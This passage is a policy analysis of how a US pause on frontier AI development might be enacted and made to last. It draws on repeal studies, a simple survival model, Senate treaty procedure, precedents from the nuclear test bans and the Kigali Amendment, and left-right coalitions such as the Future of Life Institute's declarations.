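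Outright repeal is rarer than that. Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years and found that repeals were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, reauthorizations or spending bills. Ragusa explains that sponsors of a new law can change its contents to win more votes, whereas a repeal only lets legislators choose between the current law and what came before it. The groups that benefit from a law also defend it, and the party that passed it wants to deny its rival a victory.

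Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) found in more than 130 years of data that repeals became more common when the majority party was united and had just returned from a long period in the minority. The Republicans who took Congress in the 1994 elections met both conditions. Within a few years they had helped repeal the national speed limit, the main federal cash welfare program and the law that separated commercial from investment banking. Control of the whole government was only a weak predictor of repeal by itself. Repeals were most likely in a law's first ten years and much less likely after.

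Republicans ended many of the clean-energy credits in 2025, even though they were not returning from a long minority. Ragusa had warned that Congress could effectively repeal a policy by amending or defunding it, and his data on formal repeals do not cover those methods. Pause campaigners should worry about them too, because a small amendment could exempt the models that most concern them.

Broad agreement may not make a pause law last, although people who favor a bipartisan pause often assume it would. Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* that Congress amended significant federal laws sooner when they came from diverse coalitions than when they came from strong, unified ones. Unlike a united majority, which can write the law it wants, a diverse coalition may leave disagreements for a later Congress to settle.

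That finding supports the party route less than it seems to. Maltzman and Shipan measured how long it took for a law to be first amended, and an amendment can strengthen a law. In a summary of their later research, posted on the grant database Grantome, Shipan reports that laws lasted longer when one party controlled the government, but also when the laws were less divisive and less complex. A pause that Democrats passed alone in 2029 would benefit from unified government, but it would also be divisive and complex.

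Whyman (2016), in *The roots of legislative durability*, studied 268,935 provisions of federal law from 1789 to 2012 and found that the most durable had usually gone to several committees, received long debate, and come to a vote before the last moments of a session. This may be because Congress takes more care over laws it already means to keep. Still, her results are a reason to hold hearings on a pause well before an accident creates the votes for one, so that Congress does not have to write it in a week.

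### How long consensus lasts

The House of Commons passed Britain's Climate Change Act in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3. In 2019, under the Conservative prime minister Theresa May, Parliament strengthened the act's 2050 target from an 80 percent cut in emissions to net zero. But in October 2025, the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act if her party won the next election, a promise May called a catastrophic mistake.

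By then the agreement among party leaders had lasted 17 years and five general elections, compared with three years for many of the American credits. The agreement mattered more because a British government with a majority can repeal a law without facing anything like the US Senate's 60-vote threshold. It broke down while household energy bills were high and the Conservatives were losing voters to Reform UK, a party to their right that opposes net zero. A new competitor can make it harder for a party to keep an old agreement, and a Republican who had voted for a pause could face the same pressure from a primary challenger who promised cheaper medicine and victory over China.

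American bans have done worse. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) examines the three largest campaigns since 1900 to repeal acts of Congress on domestic policy. One was against Prohibition, the constitutional ban on making, transporting and selling alcohol. Party seems to have played no role when Congress debated the amendment, and 32 states had passed their own dry laws by the time it was ratified in 1919. Democrats called for repeal in their 1932 platform, and Prohibition was repealed by the end of 1933. The Affordable Care Act began with far less agreement but survived its repeal campaign.

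Two cases cannot prove that a law's survival depends more on what it takes from people than on who voted for it. The Depression also helped end Prohibition by making taxes on alcohol attractive, and millions of Americans had been breaking the law. A halt on AI training would bind only a few companies, which would be easier to police than drinkers but could lobby for repeal far more effectively.

A benefit can also be vulnerable if people bear its burdens before they receive it. In 1988, large majorities of both parties in Congress voted to expand Medicare's coverage of very high medical costs. Older people protested that they had to pay premiums immediately for benefits they would get later, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. Congress repealed the law the next year, though Econlib's *the 1989 repeal of an entitlement* notes that this repeal does not fit all of Ragusa's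 conditions for a successful one. Under a pause, people would similarly give up new products immediately for protection they might never see working.

### Why a halt is harder to keep than a subsidy

A company that receives a tax credit knows what it would lose from repeal, and so do its workers. If a pause works, its main benefit is a disaster that does not happen, which nobody can point to as they could a new factory or a paid bill. Ragusa argues that a law is hard to repeal when the losses would fall on a small group and the gains would be spread thinly over everyone else. Repealing a pause could instead bring enormous gains to a few companies, while the added danger would fall on the whole population.

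Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* suggests how sponsors might change this. According to the book, lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of interest groups and agencies and create new groups that want to keep the reform. Airline deregulation did both. It exposed the established airlines to new competitors, and Congress closed the agency that had set fares. Kelman, who led the changes to federal purchasing rules in the 1990s, relays Patashnik's less favorable verdict on them in *How to sustain reforms* (2008). The changes won new supporters among technology suppliers and career officials, but the old interest groups remained, and members of Congress still gained more from exposing scandals than from encouraging officials to take risks. Special interests also helped to undo part of the bipartisan tax reform of 1986 (Mehrotra and Bayer).

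After a halt, the AI companies would keep their engineers, chips and income from existing products, and could use them to fight for repeal. Bankrupting the companies would weaken the opposition, but it would also hurt investors and customers. Levinson and Sachs point out that politicians can protect a policy by strengthening its allies as well as by weakening its opponents. Sponsors of a pause could strengthen its allies by funding a large program of safety research and licensing independent inspectors. Some businesses might also prefer existing AI to a new model that could replace them. All of these groups would be much smaller than the group of people who get health insurance through the Affordable Care Act.

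Doubts about a law's future can weaken it long before anyone repeals it. Maltzman and his colleagues observe in their description of the project on Grantome that people who expect a law to be rescinded have little reason to invest in complying with it. AI companies that expected a Republican victory in 2032 could keep building data centers during the halt and start several very large training runs as soon as it ended.

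If a pause lapsed under one party, a later Congress could restore it but could not undo the training done in the meantime. Other policies are easier to recover. The United States had been out of the Paris Agreement for 107 days when Biden rejoined, and the gap had done little lasting harm. A future majority can also restore a tax credit. But a company that trained a dangerous model during a year-long gap would still have it when the pause resumed. Officials might order the company to delete the model, but they could not recover released or stolen copies.

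This matters more the longer a halt needs to last. The six-month pause that the 2023 open letter called for would fit easily within one presidency. The halt in the Sanders–Casar bill might too, but the bill's ban on superintelligence is permanent. A statement that the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025 called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Nobody knows how long that would take, but if it took 12 years, the prohibition would have to survive three presidential elections.

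### Comparing the two routes

A simple model shows how enactment and survival combine. Let *c* be the chance that opponents of the pause take control in a given four-year term, and *r* the chance that they then end it. If the chances are the same in every term, the pause survives *n* terms with probability

(1 − *cr*)ⁿ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *c* is 0.5 and that opponents would end a pause passed by one party with probability 0.8 but a bipartisan one with probability 0.2. Suppose also that the party route has a 0.4 probability of producing a law and the bipartisan route has a 0.1 probability.

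| Terms (*n*) | Party law survives | Party law passes and survives | Bipartisan law survives | Bipartisan law passes and survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 24% | 90% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 14.4% | 81% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 22% | 8.6% | 73% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 13% | 5.2% | 66% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 8% | 3.1% | 59% | 5.9% |

The party route's fourfold advantage in passing a law almost disappears over three terms and is gone after about three and a half, or 14 years. On these numbers, someone who wants a few years for safety research should prefer the party route, but the bipartisan route is better for a lasting ban.

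Small changes in the inputs can reverse the result. Over three terms, the bipartisan route matches the party route if its chance of enactment rises from 10 to 12 percent. If the chance that opponents end the party route's law falls from 80 to 60 percent, that route succeeds 13.7 percent of the time. If the chance that opponents take control falls to 30 percent (*c* = 0.3), the party route succeeds 17.6 percent of the time and the bipartisan route 8.3 percent.

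For a law that Republicans opposed, a value of 0.5 for *c* is roughly consistent with recent history. Republicans took the presidency from Democrats in three of the seven elections from 2000 to 2024. They did not always have the votes in Congress to repeal a law, but they would need only the presidency to stop enforcing one.

A 40 percent chance of enactment looks too high. James Curry and Frances Lee found that few significant laws pass on party-line votes, the University of Maryland reports. Even if Democrats had a 74 percent chance at each of three successive steps (winning the elections, agreeing on a halt and getting past the filibuster), their overall chance would be only about 40 percent. The 10 percent figure for a bipartisan law may also be too high, because few Republicans have asked for a halt. If both figures are too high by the same proportion, the comparison between the routes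 does not change.

The chance of repeal is harder to judge. Ragusa's ten-year window suggests that *r* falls as a law ages. If it fell from 0.8 in the first term to 0.5 in the second and 0.2 in the third, a party-line pause would survive all three terms 40 percent of the time, and the party route would succeed 16 percent of the time overall. But laws usually become safer because people come to depend on them, and few people would depend on a pause. The value of 0.2 for a bipartisan pause could also be too low, since both Prohibition and the Medicare law of 1988 started with support from both parties.

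The chance of passing a pause and the chance of its repeal also affect each other. Scheffler traces the losses from the Affordable Care Act partly to trade-offs between getting it enacted and making it last. Sponsors who postponed a halt for several years to win votes would give opponents time to kill it before it began. An expiry date would be worse, because the law could lapse without a vote, as the assault-weapons ban did. Other concessions might make the law more durable. Suppose Democrats gave up the prison terms and the new department to get a few Republican sponsors. If the negotiations lowered their chance of passing a pause from 40 to 30 percent but also lowered the chance of repeal from 80 to 60 percent, their chance of having a pause still in force after three terms would rise from 8.6 to 10.3 percent.

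## Senate consent and an international pause

A pause law that survived every change of party would still bind only companies within reach of American law. Chinese developers could continue, and would close more of the American lead the longer the pause lasted. Because the leading companies are American, Congress could gain some time by acting alone, but a permanent ban on superintelligence would need other governments to enforce it as well. PauseAI, a campaign group, therefore asks for a treaty, and the Sanders–Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements. An agreement that bound China would also meet the main objection behind the Byrd–Hagel resolution. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, but this does not oblige either country to slow down.

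### How the Senate handles a treaty

The U.S. Senate traces the two-thirds rule for treaties to the Continental Congress, whose treaties took effect only after nine of the 13 states had approved them. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the modern procedure.

1. The president submits a signed treaty, which goes to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.
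2. The committee sends it to the full Senate or does nothing. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not lapse when a Congress ends, although the committee has to report it again if the Senate has not finished with it.
3. Senators can amend the treaty's text by simple majority.
4. They then debate a resolution of ratification. A simple majority can attach reservations and other conditions, and opponents can filibuster.
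5. The resolution passes if two-thirds of the senators present and voting support it. The president may then ratify the treaty.

The president cannot ratify a treaty without accepting the Senate's conditions, and other countries must agree to any change in the text. Opponents with 51 votes can therefore damage a treaty by adding a demand that China would refuse.

### Agreements without a two-thirds vote

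*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) cites estimates that more than 90 percent of American international agreements are executive agreements, which a president makes without the Senate's two-thirds consent. Some are based on an earlier treaty. The table compares the forms that a new agreement on AI could take.

| Form | Approval | What it could bind | How a later president could leave |
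|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of senators voting | The country, though companies would probably need a separate law | By notice under the treaty's terms, though the law on this is unsettled |
| Agreement approved by statute | Both chambers, usually with 60 senators to end debate, and the president | The country, and companies if the statute says so | Probably by notice, but the statute would stay in force until Congress repealed it |
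| President's own agreement | President alone | Only what the president already has power to do | By notice |
| Non-binding statement | President alone | Nobody, legally | By ignoring it |

A treaty would probably need an ordinary law alongside it, because Congress would almost certainly have to pass one to punish companies for forbidden training runs. The treaty route would therefore require 67 senators for the agreement and 60 for the law. Congress could instead approve the agreement by statute and set the penalties in the same bill. It approved an arms control agreement by statute in 1972, when Nixon sent the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles to both chambers. The Senate approved it by 88 to 2 and the House by 329 to 7.

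Courts have never decided which agreements must go to the Senate as treaties. Mulligan cites one scholar, John Yoo, who argues that arms control requires a treaty but that international commerce does not. Presenting a pause as arms control might appeal to Republicans, but it would also give opponents an argument for demanding 67 votes.

Those extra votes would not necessarily keep a later president in the agreement. On 7 January 2026, Trump announced that the United States was leaving more than 60 international agreements and organizations, including the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved. Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026) explains that the law is unsettled on whether a president can withdraw from such a treaty alone and whether a successor could rejoin without a new Senate vote. The convention lets a country leave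 a year after giving written notice, according to E&E News' *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*.

Jimmy Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan in much the same way, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop him. Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate Whether* quotes a lawyer who recalls the Court calling this a political question, though only four of the nine justices gave that reason. Even so, treaties with broad support have lasted longer than most American climate policies. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 by 88 to 2, and it lasted 30 years, until George W. Bush withdrew. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, lasted 31 years, until Trump withdrew.

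### Which treaties won consent

The table gives the result of ten Senate votes and the number of votes each treaty needed, given how many senators voted.

| Year | Treaty | President | Vote | Needed | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban | Kennedy (D) | 80–19 | 66 | 76% |
| 1988 | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Reagan (R) | 83–0 | 56 | 100% |
| 1988 | INF | Reagan (R) | 93–5 | 66 | 91% |
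| 1992 | START I, on long-range nuclear weapons | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 93–6 | 66 | 88% |
| 1992 | Climate convention | G. H. W. Bush (R) | Approved without a roll call | Two-thirds | Not recorded |
| 1997 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Clinton (D) | 74–26 | 67 | 53% |
| 1999 | Comprehensive Test Ban | Clinton (D) | 48–51 | 66 | 7% |
| 2010 | New START, a successor to START I | Obama (D) | 71–26 | 65 | 33% |
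| 2012 | Disability convention | Obama (D) | 61–38 | 66 | 17% |
| 2022 | Kigali Amendment on refrigerants | Biden (D) | 69–27 | 64 | 44% |

Until 1992, every treaty with a recorded count had the support of at least three-quarters of the Republicans who voted. In five votes from 1997 on, all under Democratic presidents, that share never exceeded 53 percent. When George W. Bush asked for consent to a nuclear treaty with Russia in 2003, the Senate gave it by 95 to 0. The drop in Republican support may reflect polarization, but it apparently applied to Democratic presidents' treaties rather than to treaties in general.

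Cost does not explain every defeat either. The disability convention drew on existing American law, and its supporters said it would require no new legislation. Bob Dole, a disabled veteran and former Republican leader, came to the Senate floor in a wheelchair to support it. The convention still fell five votes short, after home-schooling parents and other conservatives warned that the United Nations would interfere with families.

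The table also makes treaties look easier to pass than they are, because leaders seldom call a vote they expect to lose. SALT II, the treaty Carter signed with the Soviet Union to limit nuclear arms, never came to a vote. Neither did the conventions on biodiversity and discrimination against women. The Senate has also never voted on the Law of the Sea Convention, which it received in 1994 and the Foreign Relations Committee approved twice. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition to it, enough to defeat it if everyone voted. Clinton never submitted the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate.

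A treaty can still win Senate consent after a long delay. In 1974, Nixon signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, and the Senate approved it 98 to 0 in 1990.

### Two bans on nuclear tests

The test bans are the closest precedents for a pause, because they restricted work on more advanced weapons rather than the number of weapons a country could own. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Parents had worried about radioactive fallout in milk, so the benefit was easy to understand. But the treaty let testing continue underground, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the top U.S. military officers, made a vigorous underground testing program a condition of their support. The United States kept developing new warheads for decades.

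The 1996 treaty banned all nuclear explosions. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, held it back for two years while Democrats demanded a vote. In autumn 1999, Republican leaders scheduled one with less than two weeks' notice. Clinton did not have the votes and asked for a postponement, but some Republicans refused. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might someday need to test its aging warheads. The treaty fell 18 votes short. Bower (2008) says people considered this the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency.

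When the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, the United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. The treaty would have required no immediate change, but senators still refused to make the halt permanent. AI companies that slow down voluntarily may therefore do little to persuade the Senate to make the slowdown binding. But the United States conducted no nuclear explosion in the quarter century after the vote, so a voluntary halt can continue after a treaty fails when few people in government want to end it.

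A pause that allowed most AI research would be closer to the ban that passed. It would also have the same weakness, because companies could keep improving their methods while they waited to train larger systems.

### Why doves pay more for the same votes

People often say that only an anti-Communist like Nixon could have opened relations with China. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that a dove could have done it too, but would have had to pay more. They define hawks as politicians who will give up more spending at home to do better against a foreign rival. In their model, a politician's payoff is

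(1 − *m*) + *γ*·*m*/(*m* + *f*),

where *m* is the share of resources the country spends on its military, *f* is the rival's share, and *γ* is how much the politician values winning the international contest. Hawks have a higher *γ*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *m* is 0.3 and *f* is 0.2. A treaty would lower *m* to 0.25 and *f* to 0.1, but the rival might cheat and keep *f* at 0.2.

| President | No treaty | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
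|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (*γ* = 1.25) | 1.450 | 1.643 | 1.444 |
| Dove (*γ* = 0.8) | 1.180 | 1.321 | 1.194 |

A hawkish president gains from a treaty only if the rival complies, so senators who know less than the president can take a hawk's signature as evidence that the treaty is safe. A dove's signature gives them very little evidence, because a dove wanted to cut military spending anyway and gains even if the rival cheats.

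A dovish president can solve this problem by winning the endorsement of a senator who understands the subject and is more hawkish than most colleagues. The senator asks for a concession in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium. Other senators can trust the endorsement even though they know about the concession, because the endorser would have demanded more for an unsafe treaty.

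They tested the idea on two pairs of treaties. In 1972, the Joint Chiefs asked Nixon for new submarines and bombers in return for supporting his agreements with the Soviet Union, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do" these things anyway. Carter, who had canceled a bomber and spoken of eliminating nuclear weapons, needed the support of Senator Sam Nunn, a hawkish Georgia Democrat, for SALT II. Nunn and two colleagues asked for annual defense budget increases of at least 4 to 5 percent after inflation. Carter, who had requested 3 percent, resisted for months before announcing an increase of about 4 percent on 12 December 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan two weeks later, and he gave up on the treaty.

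The second pair is Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia and Obama's New START. The two had similar terms, but Bush's had a weaker system for checking compliance. The Senate approved Bush's unanimously. Obama offered $80 billion to modernize the nuclear arsenal, then about $4 billion more, and had at least 30 exchanges with Jon Kyl of Arizona, the Senate Republicans' deputy leader. Kyl withdrew his support anyway, so Obama had to find another endorser, Bob Corker of Tennessee.

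Four treaties are a small sample, and the Democratic presidents also faced worse international conditions. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, between Bush's treaty and Obama's, and even a hawk might have struggled to win approval for SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Some of the money for nuclear weapons would probably have been spent under any president. Still, the Senate's resistance to New START is hard to explain by the treaty's terms alone, since it was less ambitious than Bush's in several respects.

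Polarization raises the premium by widening the gap between a Democratic president and the senator whose vote decides the outcome, and by giving Republicans more to gain from denying the president a victory. In the model, both effects lead to larger payments and smaller cuts. Kreps and colleagues, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Peake, expect Democratic presidents to respond by using executive agreements instead of treaties. But Mulligan notes that executive agreements became much more common after the Second World War, when the parties were far less divided, so polarization can explain only part of the decline of treaties.

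### How the Kigali Amendment passed

The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol phases down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. *Kigali climate treaty clears Senate hurdle* (Dillon, 2022) reports that the Senate voted 64 to 30 to end debate on 20 September 2022, with more than half of Republicans opposed. The Senate gave its consent the next day by 69 to 27 (Senate Democrats, *Roll call vote*, 2022). Republicans opposed the treaty by 27 to 21, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 343*, but the 21 Republican votes in favor were enough for the Senate to consent.

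Business support made those votes much easier to win. The US Chamber of Commerce urged senators to vote yes and warned that it might count the vote in its annual scorecard, according to Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment*. An industry report had predicted 33,000 more American manufacturing jobs by 2027. American companies made substitutes for HFCs and wanted to sell them abroad. The treaty would also eventually restrict trade in HFCs with countries that stayed out.

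The United States had also already taken on most of the treaty's burden through a bipartisan 2020 law to phase down HFCs, which Trump signed. National Law Review's *U.S. Senate Approves Kigali Amendments Governing HFC Emissions* (2022) therefore predicted that the Senate's consent would have little direct legal effect at home. A group of Republicans had asked Trump to submit the treaty, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022).

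China's treatment was contentious here too, because its status as a developing country gave it more time to cut HFCs. Before the final vote, senators objected to that status by adopting an amendment from Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican (Congressional Record, 2022). Every senator who voted supported the amendment, so Republicans could vote for a climate treaty and also against special treatment for China.

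AI companies have no substitute product that a pause would help them sell. They might still prefer a treaty to a domestic halt, because a treaty would also bind their Chinese competitors. Congress could also copy the order of events, first requiring safety tests at home and then approving a treaty that extended the same tests to other countries. This order would be harder to follow with a halt, since the companies would have to stop before their competitors did.

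### Counting votes for a pause treaty

If all 56 Democrats were in favor and every senator voted, a pause treaty would need 11 Republican votes, the same number as a veto override. If only eight Republicans voted in favor but four others were absent, the treaty would still pass with exactly two-thirds, 64 to 32. A Republican who feared a primary challenge could therefore help the treaty a little by missing the vote.

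The next table applies the Republican support for earlier treaties to the new Senate, again assuming that everyone votes, so a treaty needs 67 votes to pass. In the last column, ten Democrats vote no, as would happen if the party split the way House Democrats did on the 2009 climate bill.

| If Republicans voted as they did on | Republican votes | Total with 56 Democrats | Total with 46 Democrats |
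|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 23 | 79 | 69 |
| Kigali Amendment | 19 | 75 | 65 |
| New START | 15 | 71 | 61 |
| Disability convention | 8 | 64 | 54 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 3 | 59 | 49 |

If Democrats were united behind a pause treaty, it could pass with less Republican support than New START received. If ten Democrats defected, it would fail even with as much Republican support as Kigali received. A full halt resembles the Comprehensive Test Ban more than Kigali, and AI companies would have far more reason to lobby than anyone had over nuclear tests. Kreps and colleagues warn that their theory may fit heavily lobbied issues poorly, because arms control attracts few interest groups and a president facing more of them would have to make more concessions.

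These totals are hypothetical for now, because only Trump can submit a treaty to the Senate before January 2029. Senate Democrats can hold hearings and urge him to negotiate, but they cannot negotiate or submit a treaty themselves.

### A Republican's treaty and a Democratic cause

A Republican president could probably win Senate consent more easily than a Democratic one. Many Republican voters would follow their leader, as they did in Barber and Pope's experiment, and senators would have less reason to suspect that the president had stopped worrying about China. If even Trump signed a treaty to limit superintelligence, his signature would be strong evidence that he expected China to comply.

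But the presidents who could pass a treaty most easily are also the least likely to want a strict one. In the model, a very hawkish president signs nothing, because the rival demands larger cuts than he will make. A moderate hawk signs the smallest deal the rival will accept. Trump looks like a very hawkish president. A Republican successor who wanted to stay ahead of China but feared losing control of AI might be a moderate hawk and might settle for a limit on the largest training runs, with exceptions for the military.

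Democrats would then have to decide whether to support a weak treaty from the other party. Senator John Kerry criticized Bush's 2002 treaty as exceptionally flimsy, yet no senator voted against it. If Democrats had campaigned for a pause, most would find it hard to reject a first limit on AI. Their campaign could therefore help a Republican president, who would start with most of the 56 Democrats and need only a quarter of his own party. But he might never pursue a treaty, because rivals in the Republican primary could accuse him of carrying out the Democrats' program.

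A Democratic president would have more trouble winning Senate consent. The Sanders–Casar bill would halt American development without waiting for China, so a president who had supported it would look like the dove in the model, someone who wanted to stop whether or not the rival complied. Republican senators could reasonably doubt that such a president had insisted on strict inspections. Democrats could reduce that doubt by making part of their halt conditional on China accepting the same limits, although they would lose the time that acting alone might gain.

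They would also have to be careful about what they offered in return for an endorsement. Obama won Senate support for New START partly by agreeing to modernize the arsenal the treaty limited. The equivalent for AI might be a large government program to buy chips or build military systems, which could leave the country able to train far more powerful models as soon as the pause ended. Funding stricter export controls and better intelligence on Chinese data centers would be safer, and the same intelligence could help detect cheating.

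## Left-right coalitions without a party home

A pause law or treaty would need Republican votes, which might be easier to win if neither party had adopted the cause. Some campaigners are therefore building transpartisan coalitions, in which people on the left and right work together on one issue despite disagreeing on others. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter, formed the best-known one. The coalition's supporters range from union leaders to Steve Bannon, but few of them sit in Congress, and they disagree about what the government should do.

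### Two declarations and an assembly

The alliance appeared in public on 22 October 2025 with the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck among the first signatories. They signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

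The statement is short enough for people with different plans to sign it. It does not name anyone who would judge whether scientists agreed, or explain how inspectors would find a forbidden system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Other signatories could reasonably have thought they were asking for a ban.

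In January 2026, the institute invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans to agree on a longer text. None of them knew who else was coming until they entered the room, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026). They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not say who said it. The organizers invited nobody from the AI industry because one organizer had seen corporate interests dominate similar meetings. Even the least popular item in the final text was approved by 94 percent of attendees. That is strong agreement among church leaders, union officials and Trump supporters, but the organizers had chosen the guests, and members of Congress would also have to agree on details.

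The result was the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March. One of its 33 principles repeats the October demand on superintelligence almost word for word. Others call for off-switches, independent review before developers build systems that may be hard to control, and a ban on systems designed to improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. Many, such as protecting children from chatbots and labeling AI-generated content, have little to do with catastrophe. Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so a union or church could sign mainly to protect children or jobs.

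By late November, 908 people and 313 organizations had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labor group, added its own statement asking for stronger collective bargaining rights, which many Republicans oppose. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that her union could put only so much pressure on lawmakers by itself, but that lawmakers would be nervous if it joined other unions, religious groups and allies on the other side. That would work only if lawmakers believed these groups might withhold support over AI. The Future of Life Institute cannot make that threat itself because, as a charity, it may not endorse candidates.

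The institute's polls are also weaker evidence of such pressure than they look. In its February poll, 69 percent of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, but the institute had a stake in the result and did not measure how many would change their vote over the issue.

On 15 September 2026, nearly 300 people attended the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders hoped Trump and Xi would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke next, wanted to stop the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China and to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. The two men agreed that AI companies had too much power, but Sanders's treaty would require cooperation with a government that Bannon wants to cut off.

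They could still make a bargain. Hawkish senators might demand tighter chip controls, which members of both parties already favor, in return for supporting a treaty. But Bannon has no vote in Congress with which to keep his side of the bargain, unlike Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. She backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

### Bills with sponsors from both parties

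Senator Josh Hawley has worked with Democrats on bills addressing worries about AI more than most Republicans have. In September 2025, he and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

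The table compares that bill with four others that have sponsors from both parties.

| Bill | Leading sponsors | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Mandatory federal testing before release |
| GUARD Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | No AI companions for minors |
| AI LEAD Act | Durbin (D), Hawley (R) | Lawsuits against developers of harmful products |
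| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Outside audits and a power to suspend dangerous development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Companies must be able to shut down advanced systems |

The bill to protect children has advanced more easily than the one on testing dangerous models. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act in April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves after using chatbots watched the vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking Senate leaders for a vote on their testing bill in September, a year after they introduced it. Supporters of a pause cannot bring comparable families to a hearing, because superintelligence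 has not yet harmed anyone.

Hawley is an uncertain ally for them. On 30 September 2026, he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He preferred to make companies pay for damage caused by agents they had designed recklessly. Because he distrusts AI companies as much as Sanders does, he also rejected an antitrust exemption that would let them agree to slow down together without risking prosecution for collusion.

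The FRONTIER Act comes closer to a pause. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would halt one company after officials found a danger, rather than every company until someone proved safety. A secretary who shared Trump's views might never use the power. Still, a Republican congressman has endorsed the principle that government may stop AI development.

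### The vote on state AI laws

Left and right have already won one important fight over AI in Congress together. In May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors objected, as did 40 attorneys general from both parties, children's online safety groups, and Steve Bannon.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had a particular reason to object to the ban, because her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June, she agreed with Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics pointed out that companies could use this condition to challenge almost any law. Blackburn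 abandoned the deal the next day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in proposing to remove the ban. The Senate agreed on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

That total overstates how many senators wanted strict AI laws. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 Democrats voted to remove the ban, they needed only four Republicans. Blackburn, Hawley and Susan Collins of Maine had already come out against it, and other Republicans had doubts. Once the ban was likely to fail, its remaining supporters had little reason to go on record siding with AI companies against children and musicians. Even Cruz voted to remove it. The one senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, had just announced that he would not run again.

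Senators could also vote together without agreeing on what should replace the ban. The same vote satisfied a Democrat who wanted California to regulate AI strictly and a Republican who wanted Washington to leave Tennessee alone. To create a regulator, they would have had to agree on which systems it covered, what it could forbid, and whether its rules overrode state rules. They would also have needed 60 votes, including 13 from Republicans, and the president's signature.

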